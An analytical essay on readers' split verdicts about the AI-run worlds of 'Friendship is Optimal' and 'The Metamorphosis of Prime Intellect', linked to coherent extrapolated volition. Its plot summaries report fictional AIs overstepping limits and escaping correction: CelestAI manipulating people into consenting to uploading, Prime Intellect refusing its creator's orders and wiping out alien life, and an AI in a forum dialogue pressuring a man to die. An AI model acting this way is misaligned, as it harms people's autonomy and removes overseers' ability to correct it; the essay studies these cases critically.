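# What readers' disagreement over CelestAI and Prime Intellect shows about human values

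## The two stories and the proposal to extrapolate human values

Two science fiction stories, *Friendship is Optimal* (published in 2012) by the pseudonymous Iceman and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (written in 1994 and put online in 2002) by Roger Williams, describe the same kind of event. A programmer builds a benevolent artificial intelligence, which grows powerful enough to remake the universe and from then on gives people what they want. Illness, poverty and unwanted death end. Many readers call the resulting worlds paradise, but many others find them horrifying.

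Their disagreement is relevant to anyone building a very powerful AI, who has to choose an alignment target. The target is what the system should aim at, as distinct from the engineering that makes it aim there. One well-known candidate is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, wherever those wishes agree. CEV therefore needs people to agree on some things, and a world where everyone gets what they want seems like something they would easily agree on.

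### Friendship is Optimal

The toy company Hasbro hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make Equestria Online, a multiplayer game set in the world of *My Little Pony*. Hanna, who runs the studio and is a leading AI researcher, builds an AI to operate the game. The AI is called CelestAI because it appears to players as the pony ruler Princess Celestia. According to TV Tropes' fan-written plot guide to *Friendship is Optimal*, Hanna gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". She builds it because Loki, an AI from her previous game, had begun to show signs of wanting to take over the world before her team shut it down, and she fears that somebody else's badly designed system will destroy humanity. Her fear proves justified when a depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI that starts making a plague to fix every human face in a smile, and CelestAI has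 to shut it down.

At first people only play the game. Then CelestAI invents uploading, which copies a person's mind into a computer and destroys the original brain. The person wakes up in Equestria as a pony and never ages. Many of the first to upload have terminal illnesses. A girl named Rachel runs away from her abusive mother to an uploading centre. David, a lonely student, agrees to upload after CelestAI uses his failures at dating to persuade him.

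CelestAI may not upload anyone or remake their mind without their spoken or written consent. But Hanna's definition of consent requires only the right words, even if the person is drunk or doesn't understand them. Lars, who backed the uploading business for the money, says them at a centre after CelestAI has got him drunk. CelestAI also may not coerce people, but the definition of coercion in its code allows it to arrange a person's circumstances until they agree.

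The same method works on people who have already uploaded. After a miserable first month as a pony, Lars learns that CelestAI could have altered his brain to make him enjoy the life, and that he would have refused if it had offered at the start. He demands to know why it did not persuade him to want the change. CelestAI only stares at him, and he realises that it used the miserable month to persuade him. He asks for the alteration and gets it.

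Uploaded people live in "shards", separate worlds that CelestAI designs around one person or a few. It fills each shard with companions suited to the people it is designed for. David's has roughly twenty mares to every stallion, and the ratio in Lars's approaches a hundred to one. David's girlfriend Butterscotch begins as a character in the game. After he uploads, CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own, which makes her a real mind, and edits parts of her past, including a history of constant bullying. There is still some traffic between shards. For example, a friend of David's keeps a coffee shop that connects to David's world only occasionally. Physical pain is slight, but people can still suffer mentally. CelestAI will let a person die if they ask to and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

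Outside Equestria, society collapses as people in essential but unrewarding jobs leave to live there. A few decades later, the last man on Earth dies, having never agreed to upload. CelestAI breaks the planet down into computing hardware, then does the same to the solar system, the galaxy and the galaxies beyond. It treats the aliens it meets according to the definition of "human" that Hanna wrote. One species that most people would not call human happens to fit, so CelestAI brings it into Equestria. It turns others into raw material, and probably nobody inside Equestria will ever find out.

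### The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Lawrence, the programmer in Williams's novel, builds his computers to obey the Three Laws of Robotics devised by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The First Law forbids a machine to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to preserve itself unless that conflicts with the other two. After a gunman opens fire on Lawrence in a television studio, his newest machine, Prime Intellect, refuses a direct order to let him appear live again, which annoys Lawrence but also makes him rather proud.

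Prime Intellect runs on chips that use the "Correlation Effect", a fictional quirk of quantum physics that lets them signal each other instantly. It works out that the effect can also move matter at any distance. Lawrence, alarmed, tries to add three prohibitions to the First Law. The machine accepts a ban on altering a human being without permission and a ban on interpreting the contents of a person's mind to understand or predict what the person will do. It rejects the third, a ban on using technology to manipulate people's surroundings without their permission, because it is already saving a life.

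Prime Intellect saves Caroline Hubert, who is 106, has advanced cancer, and is dying of a morphine overdose in a nearby hospital. It restarts her heart and removes the drug and the tumours molecule by molecule. To treat her better, it builds itself more hardware, which it uses to read a medical encyclopaedia, and it learns that old age will kill every other human being too. Lawrence knows he could try to shut it down with the circuit breakers in the basement, but he cannot make himself do it.

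For a while Prime Intellect makes planets to order for people who don't want to share their land. Then a few people kill themselves in ways it cannot prevent. TV Tropes' *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* gives these suicides as Prime Intellect's reason for the Change, when it moves all of humanity into Cyberspace, a simulation where it controls everything and can undo any death. The Change also ends life on about four hundred other planets. In Williams's seventh chapter, Lawrence insists that these worlds are only "inactive", but admits that they have little chance of ever running again. Lawrence had defined "human" to exclude aliens, and Prime Intellect saw them as a very small risk of very great harm to the humans it had to protect.

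Nearly six hundred years later, Caroline is young, healthy and furious. She is a Death Jockey, one of a group who have themselves killed in painful and elaborate ways for sport. Their contracts keep Prime Intellect from stepping in until the moment of death, when it restores them. She has used such a contract, with no time limit, to take revenge on AnneMarie, the nurse whose morphine thefts had led to the overdose. AnneMarie lost her mind and became one of the people who do nothing but stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. Prime Intellect has required time limits ever since.

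When Caroline learns about the aliens, she sets out to confront Lawrence, who hides on an artificial planet behind a puzzle meant to keep visitors away. She builds a boat and rows and sails for 186 days to reach him. She expects him to be a tyrant, but he is a tired man who can only watch Prime Intellect's mind on a screen and has had no power to change it since the day it saved her.

Lawrence shows Caroline a set of numbers. Under each Law, Prime Intellect divides the impact of taking an action by the impact of not taking it, and it must act when the result falls below one. The figure for reversing the Change was once 37. It fell to about 12 when AnneMarie went mad, and it is 4.6 by the time Caroline sees it. She tells Prime Intellect that a person must have something to fight or work for to be human, and that she has not been human since the Change. She calls direct stimulation of the brain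 a black hole because nobody who falls in comes out, and says that, given eternity, everybody will fall in. She concludes that the Change will end up causing more death than it prevented. The figure settles at 1.12. Lawrence, who has spent centuries trying to prevent the reversal, considers her argument and tells Prime Intellect that he agrees, which lowers the figure to 1.002. He then asks it to begin stimulating the pleasure centre of his own brain. The figure drops to 0.999, and the world dissolves.

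Caroline and Lawrence wake naked and young on an Earth with no other people and nothing man-made on it. They walk to the Ozarks, raise children and grow old. Lawrence dies forty-two years after the fall of Prime Intellect. Caroline dies thirty-one years after him, having told the story to her eldest daughter and sworn her to secrecy.

Williams leaves open whether any of this last part is real. In an essay on the novel, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he suggests that the pair may yet wake up in Cyberspace, in which case the empty Earth was Prime Intellect's attempt to work out how to keep people happy in the long run. *So what happend to the Transmigration?* describes his plan for a sequel, which assumes that everybody does wake up there. He also does not offer the ending as a recommendation. In *Technical Background*, he says that he is not a Luddite, that he has no wish to join the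 couple in their wilderness, and that he did not really agree with the novel's gloomy view of technology even while writing it.

### What each machine listens to

Williams argues that Prime Intellect went wrong because the Three Laws do not separate short-term goals from the larger purposes that ought to govern them. The machine therefore has no ethical system, only a set of goals framed "in terms of immediate human desires". Such goals might be adequate for a laboratory computer, but not for a machine with the powers of a god. Williams thinks Lawrence's worst mistake was to build a machine that would not let him correct it.

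Williams explains why the people in Cyberspace are so unhappy by pointing to card counters he had known in casinos. They had mastered blackjack so completely that they could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He thinks pleasure comes from being changed by what one does, and everyone in the novel has run out of ways to change that interest them. If the empty Earth is a simulation, Prime Intellect has finally learned that what people think they need is an unreliable guide to what they do need.

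TV Tropes credits CelestAI with complete knowledge of the minds it has uploaded, and it acts on its own model of what each person values, whatever the person asks for. Prime Intellect is forbidden to look inside a mind. It works from a fixed idea of harm and, within that limit, acts on what people tell it, which the blurb on Goodreads' page for *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* calls "every stated human desire". The ban on reading minds does not protect people from their own requests. If someone asks Prime Intellect to stimulate a particular neuron, it complies, because the request describes a physical act and requires no understanding of what the neuron does. The people in Caroline's black hole got there through a series of such requests. CelestAI would have judged whether each request served the person's values and steered the person accordingly.

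A reader who recoils from Cyberspace may be objecting to a machine that gives people what they say they want. That objection doesn't apply to Equestria, where any problem lies in CelestAI's model of what people value, its insistence on ponies, or the means it uses to achieve its goals.

### Idealization and coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had the first kind of machine in mind when he advised anyone who finds a genie in a bottle to lock it away unless it attends to the owner's volition, not just the owner's decisions. In his example, Fred faces two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, wrongly guessing that it is there. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B but hands him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

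Working out what Fred would choose if he knew about the diamond is a small example of idealization, which means imagining what a person would want with full information, clear reasoning and time to reflect. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives three ways to idealize a person: they learn more facts, consider more arguments, and come to know themselves better, with some gain in self-control. The values they would then hold are their idealized values, which can differ greatly from their present ones. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and sincerely believes that he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred of Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. On Yudkowsky's reading, Fred's volition does not include the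 murder.

CEV applies this to everyone at once. The 2004 paper defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we hope to be, and had matured in one another's company. Yudkowsky included the last condition because people form their values among other people, and he did not want to extrapolate what each would become alone in a padded cell. The AI would then act only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

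Whether a wish coheres depends on how many people would hold it, how strongly they would hold it, and how free of self-contradiction it is, weighed against the strength of the opposition. Unanimity is not required, and a bare majority is not enough, since a weak and confused preference among 60 percent of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one among 10 percent. Arbital gives two contrasting examples. Nearly everyone, however much they learned, would not want a superintelligence to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People might never agree on the best pizza topping, so the AI should leave that choice to them.

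CEV could easily handle disagreement if every dispute came from a mistake or a difference in taste, such as which pizza to order. In this report, "convergence" means that different people's idealized values agree or nearly agree, and "lasting divergence" means that they still conflict after every error of fact and reasoning has been corrected. (Yudkowsky's paper also speaks of extrapolation that "converges", but there the word concerns whether one can predict humanity's future choices at all.) Even according to Arbital's sympathetic account, it is unlikely that every human being carries the same implicit moral questions, and two people might expect their extrapolated wishes to conflict.

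Whether to live forever in a made-to-measure world like Equestria or Cyberspace, among companions that a machine designed, is about as large a choice as anyone could face, and a single powerful AI might have to make it for everybody. The readers who disagree about it have only reacted to a story, and their values have not been idealized. Their disagreement still raises the question of whether there is one thing that humanity would want.

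## What readers have said about the two worlds

The clearest report that *Friendship is Optimal* divides its readers is a single sentence in Gwern Branwen's *MLP: Immanetizing The Equestrian*, a long review of the cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. Gwern writes that the story split readers "impressively evenly" between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. The typical reaction, according to Gwern, was that Equestria "would be hell, but it's better than our world today".

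This is one observer's impression, mentioned in passing before a discussion of the cartoon's art and songs. Gwern does not say how many readers there were or how to tell which side a reader was on. The typical reaction, that Equestria would be hell but an improvement, suggests that sorting them would be hard. Someone who reacts that way belongs with the horrified if the question is whether Equestria is a good place to live, but with the enthusiasts if the question is whether to swap the present world for it. If that reaction really was typical, some readers on opposite sides of Gwern's split may have held much the same opinion.

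Readers of both stories have judged whether the worlds they describe are good or bad in scattered reviews and comments. These show that readers disagree, but not how many are on each side. Nobody seems to have polled the readers of either story or counted the opinions on LessWrong, the forum about rationality and AI where Iceman announced *Friendship is Optimal* in November 2012.

Star ratings don't solve this problem, despite their number, because people rate the book rather than the world in it. On Goodreads, *Friendship is Optimal* has 485 ratings, about 81 percent of them four or five stars, and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* has just over 6,000, about 74 percent of them four or five stars. A reviewer called Sundararaman R. took one star off *Friendship is Optimal* for sloppy writing and thought it otherwise did excellently what it set out to do, but also found it creepier than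 *Cupcakes*, a notoriously gory story from the same fandom.

### Verdicts on Equestria

Approval of Equestria is easy to find but usually qualified. One Goodreads reviewer insisted in February 2015 that the story is "a utopia not a dystopia!" The reviewer thought humanity could conceivably do a little better, but that hardly any plausible future comes close. The same reviewer granted that the events are definitely a dystopia for every other species in the universe but one. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI* also called the story a utopia, and would choose its world over the present one. In 2024, another Goodreads reviewer did not think this utopia "too awful", and had begun wondering in the middle of the day what it was like to be a pony.

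The Eldraeverse's author, whose science fiction setting has its own benevolent superintelligence, takes the same side, with less enthusiasm. In a 2016 post on the story, the author acknowledges its "cosmic horror elements" and objects to an AI that creates minds to satisfy other minds without first checking whether the values it is satisfying are sane or ethical. But the author still calls humanity "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" compared with everyone else who tries to build a godlike AI, because most people continue as minds recognisably descended from their earlier selves.

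Others reject the place entirely. Sundararaman R. could not see it as utopian "in any sense" and likened it to the drugged contentment of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Dove Daniel, another Goodreads reviewer, called the story a horrifying look at an AI with mostly the right parameters, but noted that many readers treat it as a utopia. Gwern described the same split, also without giving numbers. A third account comes from a 2020 reviewer writing in Russian, who knew many people who would reflexively recoil from the ending and find it hard to call the story anything but horror.

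*YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a fan-edited TV Tropes page for reactions on which opinions differ, lists the story under "Misaimed Fandom". The label is for fans who admire something the author meant them to find disturbing. According to the entry, some people "needed it explained to them" that the story is supposed to be cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. The editors had evidently come across readers who saw Equestria as a wish come true. Those readers weren't necessarily mistaken, since a person can know that the author intended horror and still want to live there.

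The Goodreads reviewer inkoguto nearly takes that position. inkoguto thinks the pony fans are right that Equestria is a utopia, at least compared with our world, but wrong to want to force everybody into it and close off every other possibility. inkoguto also recalls, without citing a source, that Yudkowsky once said he would have made the virtual Equestria more obviously flawed, for example by giving the ponies a limited lifespan. inkoguto thought this might have made a better cautionary tale but a shallower story.

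Iceman's own remarks do little to settle the disagreement. Sundararaman R. quotes him describing the subject as what follows from getting an AI's goals "mostly right", a phrase that either camp could adopt. The fan author Chatoyance set another story, *Caelum Est Conterrens* (roughly, "heaven is terrifying"), in the same world. In a comment on it that is evidently his, Iceman concedes that it was fair to criticise the original for having CelestAI talk to everyone in the same way. He thinks the new story could give CelestAI a different voice as long as it followed its programming to the logical conclusion, but he does not discuss whether that conclusion is good.

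*Caelum Est Conterrens* follows Síofra, a middle-aged woman who loves the game and has to decide what emigrating for good would mean. Comments on the opening chapters range from delight to fright. One reader squealed with pleasure along with Síofra as she took the game home, and wondered whether that was wrong. Another wrote, "I'm frightened... and yet I have no idea why." When a reader called the first chapter creepy, someone asked whether that feeling was just left over from Iceman's story. The reader agreed that it probably was, but was still disturbed that CelestAI had immediately pronounced Síofra's unusual name correctly. The other replied that games are supposed to work like that. Síofra has only started playing at this point, so the exchange shows more about how far these readers trusted CelestAI than about what they thought of life in Equestria.

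Many readers see Equestria as both good and bad. Facedeer, on Goodreads, saw both a horrifying end of humanity and a triumphant ascent to utopia, "a little of both", and Aaron Gertler quoted the line and agreed. A reviewer in 2016 suggested that the story might depict both the greatest genocide imaginable and the creation of countless utopias. Rebecca, who had never watched the cartoon, wrote in 2023 that even a benevolent AI could create a dystopia, but also that a virtual world built to fulfil her desires was "sorely tempting". A reviewer in 2019 thought Equestria was a good outcome by utilitarian standards, which count only how well everyone's life goes, but instinctively felt that it was a bad one. The reviewer compared this reaction to how a Catholic might feel about an ordinary "good" singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world.

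These readers are hard to count on one side or the other because each has conflicting views, and they also disagree with each other. If a survey offered only "utopia" and "dystopia", each of them would have to choose one.

### Verdicts on Cyberspace

Goodreads lists 753 reviews of *Prime Intellect* and 50 of *Friendship is Optimal*, but much of what readers wrote about *Prime Intellect* concerns its sex and violence. One reviewer expected a book about artificial intelligence and "got pornography instead". Another, who posts as Science and Fiction, admired the chapters about the machine but spent much of a very long review asking why nobody had adequately warned readers about the rest.

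Williams also does much more than Iceman to steer readers' judgment. His website for the novel describes a future with no war, no sickness, no fear and no limits, "...and nothing to do." In the jacket copy he writes that Caroline can have anything she wants "except the sense that her life has meaning". Anyone who reads this before starting the novel already knows its criticism of Cyberspace, and then sees the place mainly through a woman who hates it. *Friendship is Optimal* has nobody in Caroline's position. Facedeer found that it gave "no clear answer, which leaves the reader thinking".

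Plenty of readers accept what Caroline says. On Goodreads, Paweł wrote, "The paradise is hell. Immortality is death." Kristóf Gazsó took the point to be that a superintelligent AI can do its best to serve humanity and still produce meaninglessness and misery. Ahmed agreed that people need to work towards something to be happy. He called the idea very insightful and noted that it is also a basic tenet of the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American who carried out a bombing campaign against industrial society. Paul Samael argues more mildly in his review that if people can do anything and live forever, nothing is at stake for them, so everything becomes meaningless.

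One reviewer on LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, thinks the process has already begun. The reviewer points to how people use dating apps and online pornography now that they have access to all the world's knowledge, and calls the hope for a magical leader a "road to Hell".

Daniel Miessler (2015), in *Summary: Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, draws the more troubled conclusion that happiness seems to come from succeeding in the face of struggle, so removing the drives that make people suffer would remove their happiness too. He first suggests engineering safe experiences that satisfy those drives, but then asks why someone who is already manufacturing experience at that level shouldn't send happiness straight to the brain. Miessler wrote these notes mainly to remember the book, so it is hard to tell which opinions are Williams's and which are his own.

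Other readers think Caroline is wrong. The harshest is Matheus, who called her the novel's real villain in a 2019 Goodreads review. He argues that Prime Intellect's world was perfect and that Caroline killed billions of people because she felt moody, when she could have asked the machine to take the feeling away and only pride stopped her. He adds that the book never shows that other people are as depressed as she is, and that most seem to have adapted well. A LibraryThing reviewer also complains that humans are supposed to go off the rails when they have plenty, "except that by the story's own light, 99.99% of people don't."

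Gavin, on Goodreads, makes the same objection at greater length. He points out that the reader hears only about "the 100 most monstrous and maladapted" and nothing about how trillions of other people live. Williams mentions that scientists ran out of questions for Prime Intellect within a month. Gavin replies that mathematicians and literary critics never would. He considers Caroline a failure who has had 600 years to become wise or make some meaning for herself and has done neither.

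These critics have found a real gap in Williams's argument that everyone in the novel has run out of ways to grow. He gives only three examples: Lawrence, who can't fix the computer; Caroline; and her friend Fred, a serial killer who can't kill anybody. A reader could accept that all three are miserable and still expect a schoolteacher or a gardener to be fine. The novel has too little evidence about ordinary people to settle the matter, so readers rely on their own ideas about human nature.

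However, readers can disagree with Caroline without liking Cyberspace. Gavin praises the novel for showing how an AI that is 90 percent aligned can still be terrible. William Hertling, who also writes novels about AI, thought the ending would satisfy Caroline but not him, and probably not most people. He was judging her empty Earth, and could have disliked Cyberspace just as much. Brian, who reviewed the book in December 2025, mostly rejects the idea that people need pain and adversity to be fulfilled, but he does not say he would want to live under Prime Intellect. Among the critics described here, only Matheus calls that world perfect.

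Readers of *Prime Intellect* therefore disagree mostly about the book's argument, and their split shouldn't be counted as another even division between paradise and horror. There is no report like Gwern's for this novel. Its framing probably pulls readers towards condemning Cyberspace, though Caroline may push some the other way. Alicia Mogollon found Caroline controlling, petty and stuck in her own ideology, and hoped she would react to Prime Intellect very differently herself. Vlad Sitalo, one of the few reviewers to compare the stories directly, thought *Friendship is Optimal* was similar but "more positive in general".

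A few readers take a middle position here too. On The StoryGraph, another review site, shardertarik contrasts Williams's novel with *Star Trek*, in which people who no longer have to provide for themselves spend their time learning and exploring. In Williams's world, they get so bored that only brushes with death excite them. The reviewer, who is hopeful about AI, expects each vision to turn out partly right.

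### Who these readers are

These readers are not a representative sample. They picked up an odd story, mostly finished it, and cared enough to write about it in public, usually in English. Many of those who wrote about *Friendship is Optimal* come from two overlapping groups, people who like ponies and people who already think about superintelligent AI. Gertler recommends the story to transhumanists, who want to use technology to escape human limits such as ageing and death, to people who hate transhumanism, and to rationalists, the community around LessWrong. Two other Goodreads reviewers mention *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's own fan fiction. One had just reread it and wanted something similar, and the other tells readers who enjoyed it that they are on the right track.

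The audience for *Prime Intellect* is also unusual. One Goodreads reviewer, Radu, was surprised by the "rather luddite" last chapter because most of the book's fans are "rather die-hard technology lovers". Another, Topcliffe, found it on a list of the most disturbing books. Hertling estimates that its themes make it unsuitable for 80 percent of people, many of whom have probably never opened it.

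This selection probably makes both worlds look better than they would to the general public. Readers who already expect minds to run on computers, and hope to try it, have fewer objections to overcome before accepting Equestria. People who can't stand ponies are unlikely to finish the story, and those who think uploading is nonsense may not judge the world at all. Stonkus McDonkus, the harshest reviewer on the Goodreads page, doubted that a human consciousness could be uploaded and found the premise too preposterous to take seriously, even as a warning.

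An interest in AI can also have the opposite effect. People who worry about badly designed systems will look for the flaw in this one. The reviewer who wrote of genocide and utopias in 2016 did so, and read the story as a warning about an AI that "almost works". It is unclear how far the two effects cancel out.

The narrowness of the sample makes the disagreement more interesting in one respect. Many of these readers share a language, a taste for science fiction and a familiarity with arguments about AI, yet they reached opposite verdicts on the same text. A wider sample would include people who differ in religion, age and upbringing, all of which might affect what they think of living forever as a pony. But it could just as easily produce a large majority on one side, if most people outside these circles share the same gut reaction.

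Reviews also over-represent strong feelings, because a person who found Equestria mildly pleasant or mildly sad has little reason to post about it. The hundreds of e-mails Williams received in the months after he put his novel online might have been a better source, but he does not say how many of the senders liked Cyberspace.

Counting the surviving reviews would give a misleading total because some appear more than once. On Goodreads, Hugo Sereno Ferreira calls the novel "philosophically simplistic" and finds it strange that people seek immortality from religion but recoil when technology offers it. Nearly the same text, with the same date, is on Uros Nedic's blog as *Review of Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2014). Hertling's review is on both Goodreads and LibraryThing. A language model probably wrote a polished Goodreads review from January 2026, which faults Williams for assuming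 that people without the threat of death will sink into depravity and apathy, because it ends with the stray word "GPT".

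## What the readers are disagreeing about

Two people who want the same things can reach opposite verdicts on Equestria if one thinks uploading kills you and the other thinks it is like falling asleep. Their disagreement would show nothing about human values. Philosophers face the same problem in real moral disputes, and some have developed a test for it.

### How philosophers test a disagreement

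We can test whether a dispute is about values by ruling out every other explanation and seeing whether people still disagree. The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried this in the field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, he found that most anthropologists' reports gave little idea of how much moral disagreement came from beliefs about religion or the cosmos, so he studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest himself and published his findings in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long, and an informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, but his informants did not think that animals feel no pain or that a bird would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference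 of attitude".

Brandt had been looking for what John Doris and Alexandra Plakias later called a "defusing explanation", one that traces a moral disagreement to some limitation in the people who disagree or in their circumstances, so that the disagreement would disappear in better conditions. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, lists the usual ones. People may be applying the same principle in different circumstances. They may lack facts about the case, or differ over a background question such as which religion is true or whether a foetus is a person. They may have something to gain, or cling to a belief irrationally. A disagreement is fundamental if it would remain even after all these faults were corrected. Fundamental disagreement is close to what this report calls lasting divergence.

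Doris and Plakias's main example comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who sent letters to employers across the United States from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but no more sympathetic to the thief. The encyclopedia entry, which Doris co-wrote, applies the test to this difference. Southerners would presumably excuse anyone in the applicant's position, so they are not just favouring themselves. Both groups agree about what happened in the bar, and there is no evidence that either reasons badly. The entry tentatively concludes that the disagreement might well persist in ideal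 conditions.

Fitzpatrick describes another study that is closer to the case of readers judging a story. Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent read about officials who frame an innocent man for murder to prevent a deadly riot. The Americans tended to say that the officials had done wrong, and the Chinese students that they had done right. The two groups gave much the same answers when asked whether the man would suffer and whether the riot would have caused suffering, which makes it harder to attribute their disagreement to different beliefs about what happens in the story.

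Fitzpatrick is not convinced that such disagreements are fundamental. Most moral judgments are quick intuitions, he argues, and few people have tried to make theirs consistent, as many philosophers think moral inquiry requires. The students' values may also have been more alike than their answers. The Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the man's punishment, so they probably cared about his liberty but gave more weight to peace in the town. But if an AI had to choose one world for everybody, a lasting difference in how people weigh the same values could be as much of a problem as a difference in the values themselves.

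Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a fault to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of emotion, which some people think distorts moral judgment and others think can inform it. According to the entry, confident estimates of how much disagreement is fundamental are premature until somebody settles such questions. This matters for the Goodreads reviewer who thought Equestria was a good outcome by utilitarian standards but felt it was a bad one. If the feeling is a bias, idealization should remove it, but if the reviewer has noticed something that utilitarianism leaves out, reflection should strengthen the objection.

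The test can separate the things readers may be disagreeing about, though it won't give a clear result for these two stories. There are at least six: whether an upload is the same person, what happens in the text, what baseline to compare these worlds with, whether it matters how people came to live in them, whether the companions and the aliens count, and what makes a life worth living.

### Whether an upload is the same person

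According to one entry in TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of disturbing afterthoughts about the story, everybody who uploads is dead, and Equestria contains only copies who don't know they are copies. A reader who believes this sees the story as humanity consenting to its own extinction, however pleasant the copies' lives are.

In the LessWrong thread where a commenter called the story a utopia, the original poster thought Equestria was a dystopia but had trouble explaining why, and wrote a short dialogue about an AI that was supposed to be even safer than CelestAI. The AI offers to upload a man called B, which would destroy his brain. When B hesitates, it scans him harmlessly and returns a week later to report that his copy is living happily in a simulation. B is delighted until the AI announces that it will now kill him, because the resources he would use in an ordinary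 lifetime could give his copy eons of wonderful life. The copy is begging him to agree.

B points out that the AI may not touch him without explicit permission. The AI mentions that his neighbour has already killed his own wife to provide for the couple's copies. B orders it to stop trying to persuade him, so it instead predicts that, unless he agrees to die, an AI that has just come into existence inside the simulation will have made a place where his copies can suffer.

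One commenter liked the dialogue for showing that uploading doesn't solve anyone's problems, but creates a new person without them while the original still has them. They also called destructive uploading murder or suicide. Someone replied that it is like going to sleep and waking up, because the copy has the same memories and sense of having been there all along. The first commenter answered that it is like going to sleep and never waking up, since there is no soul to transfer and neither copy could feel what the other feels.

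Another reply describes a person who learns that they live in a simulation that deletes and recreates them every midnight. The person goes on a drinking binge, reasoning that somebody else will have the hangover, and wakes up feeling terrible. The reply then argues that a consciousness is a pattern, so nothing is left to transfer once the pattern is in the computer. The objector still insists that "dead is dead", however many smart people convince themselves otherwise.

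Nobody in this exchange relied on a fact about brains or computers that the others denied. That makes the disagreement look fundamental by Brandt's standard, but whether a person survives is not obviously a question of values. If the question has an answer, people who knew more and had thought longer ought to find it, and the disagreement would end. Some of the disagreement already depends on how the upload is done. TV Tropes notes that some spin-off writers try to get around the objection by having CelestAI move neurons into the computer one at a time while the brain stays conscious.

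The question may also have no answer. Fitzpatrick mentions that personhood might have vague boundaries, which would leave some moral questions without a definite answer, and the same could be true of survival. People would then disagree only about what they care about, and someone who wants their memories and character to continue might never agree with someone who wants their particular brain to continue. Idealization would probably resolve much of the dispute about uploading, but the remaining dispute would be about final values.

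### What happens in the stories

Readers also disagree about the facts of the story. TV Tropes suggests that people sometimes miss the warning in *Friendship is Optimal* because Equestria seems so pleasant. Readers can also miss Iceman's explanation, given outside the story, that CelestAI values the ponies it creates as much as humans. A reader who thinks the ponies are elaborate puppets imagines a much lonelier Equestria, with far fewer possible victims, than a reader who thinks they are people.

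Boredom is another example. According to TV Tropes, Equestria keeps growing for hundreds of millions of years with no sign that most people are getting tired of it, and anyone who gets bored can ask CelestAI to remove the feeling. A reader who expects everyone there to end up as miserable as Caroline contradicts the story, but may be right about what would really happen.

Readers of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* can't be sure whether Caroline killed anyone. Matheus held her responsible for billions of deaths, but she killed nobody if everybody wakes up in Cyberspace, as in the sequel Williams planned.

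Someone could clear this up without idealization by giving all the readers the same list of events to judge. If the author left out a detail, readers can't discover it through reflection, but whoever writes the list can supply it.

### Better than what?

The commenter who called Equestria a utopia said that it preserves much of what is valuable and that its people seem satisfied. The commenter was comparing it with the present world, not with the best possible one. They suspected that the argument might be about definitions and recommended giving up the words "utopia" and "dystopia". The dialogue's author agreed, and regretted how much time people waste arguing over what a word refers to. Dropping the words narrowed the disagreement, but the author still thought that the story ended badly and that humanity was lucky CelestAI had not done something worse.

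Gwern's "typical reaction", that Equestria would be hell but better than today, need not conflict with the verdict that it is a utopia. Imagine two readers who both rank four futures in this order, from best to worst:

best possible future > Equestria > the world as it is now > extinction

One reader calls Equestria a utopia compared with today's world, while the other calls it hell compared with the best possible future. A survey that collected only these labels would show disagreement, even though both readers would make the same choice between any two of these futures.

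They might still disagree about a gamble. Suppose both score futures from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best possible, and both give today's world 15. The enthusiast gives Equestria 90 and the horrified reader gives it 20. If they had to choose between Equestria for certain and an even chance of the best future or extinction, the gamble would be worth 50 to each of them, so the enthusiast should take Equestria and the horrified reader should gamble. Someone deciding whether to switch on an imperfect AI or wait for a better one faces a similar choice, so knowing that people rank the outcomes alike would not be enough to tell which option they would prefer.

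Other readers compare CelestAI with the AI that humanity would otherwise get. A commenter on the LessWrong thread accepted that something like Equestria is probably what we should aim for, because powerful AI is mostly inevitable and many outcomes are far worse. The Eldraeverse's author made the same comparison in calling humanity absurdly lucky, but added that a better AI would have had tighter consent rules and some ethical constraints. These judgments depend partly on how likely a disaster is, and people with the same information should come closer to agreeing on that. But a question that specified the baseline would remove most of the confusion before anyone had to idealize readers' views.

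### How people came to be there

Many objections to Equestria concern CelestAI's methods. TV Tropes' page of afterthoughts points out that it never stops asking people to upload and that any yes counts, even one said in anger or frustration. Someone who wants to stay human therefore has to refuse every time, for life. The page also says that CelestAI lets one man who refuses die when it could have given him medical help.

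A reader who judges only by results can reply that the people who gave in are happy. Lars, for example, is content once CelestAI has changed his brain so that he enjoys being a pony. But he would be just as content if CelestAI had treated him badly, so his contentment is poor evidence that it treated him well.

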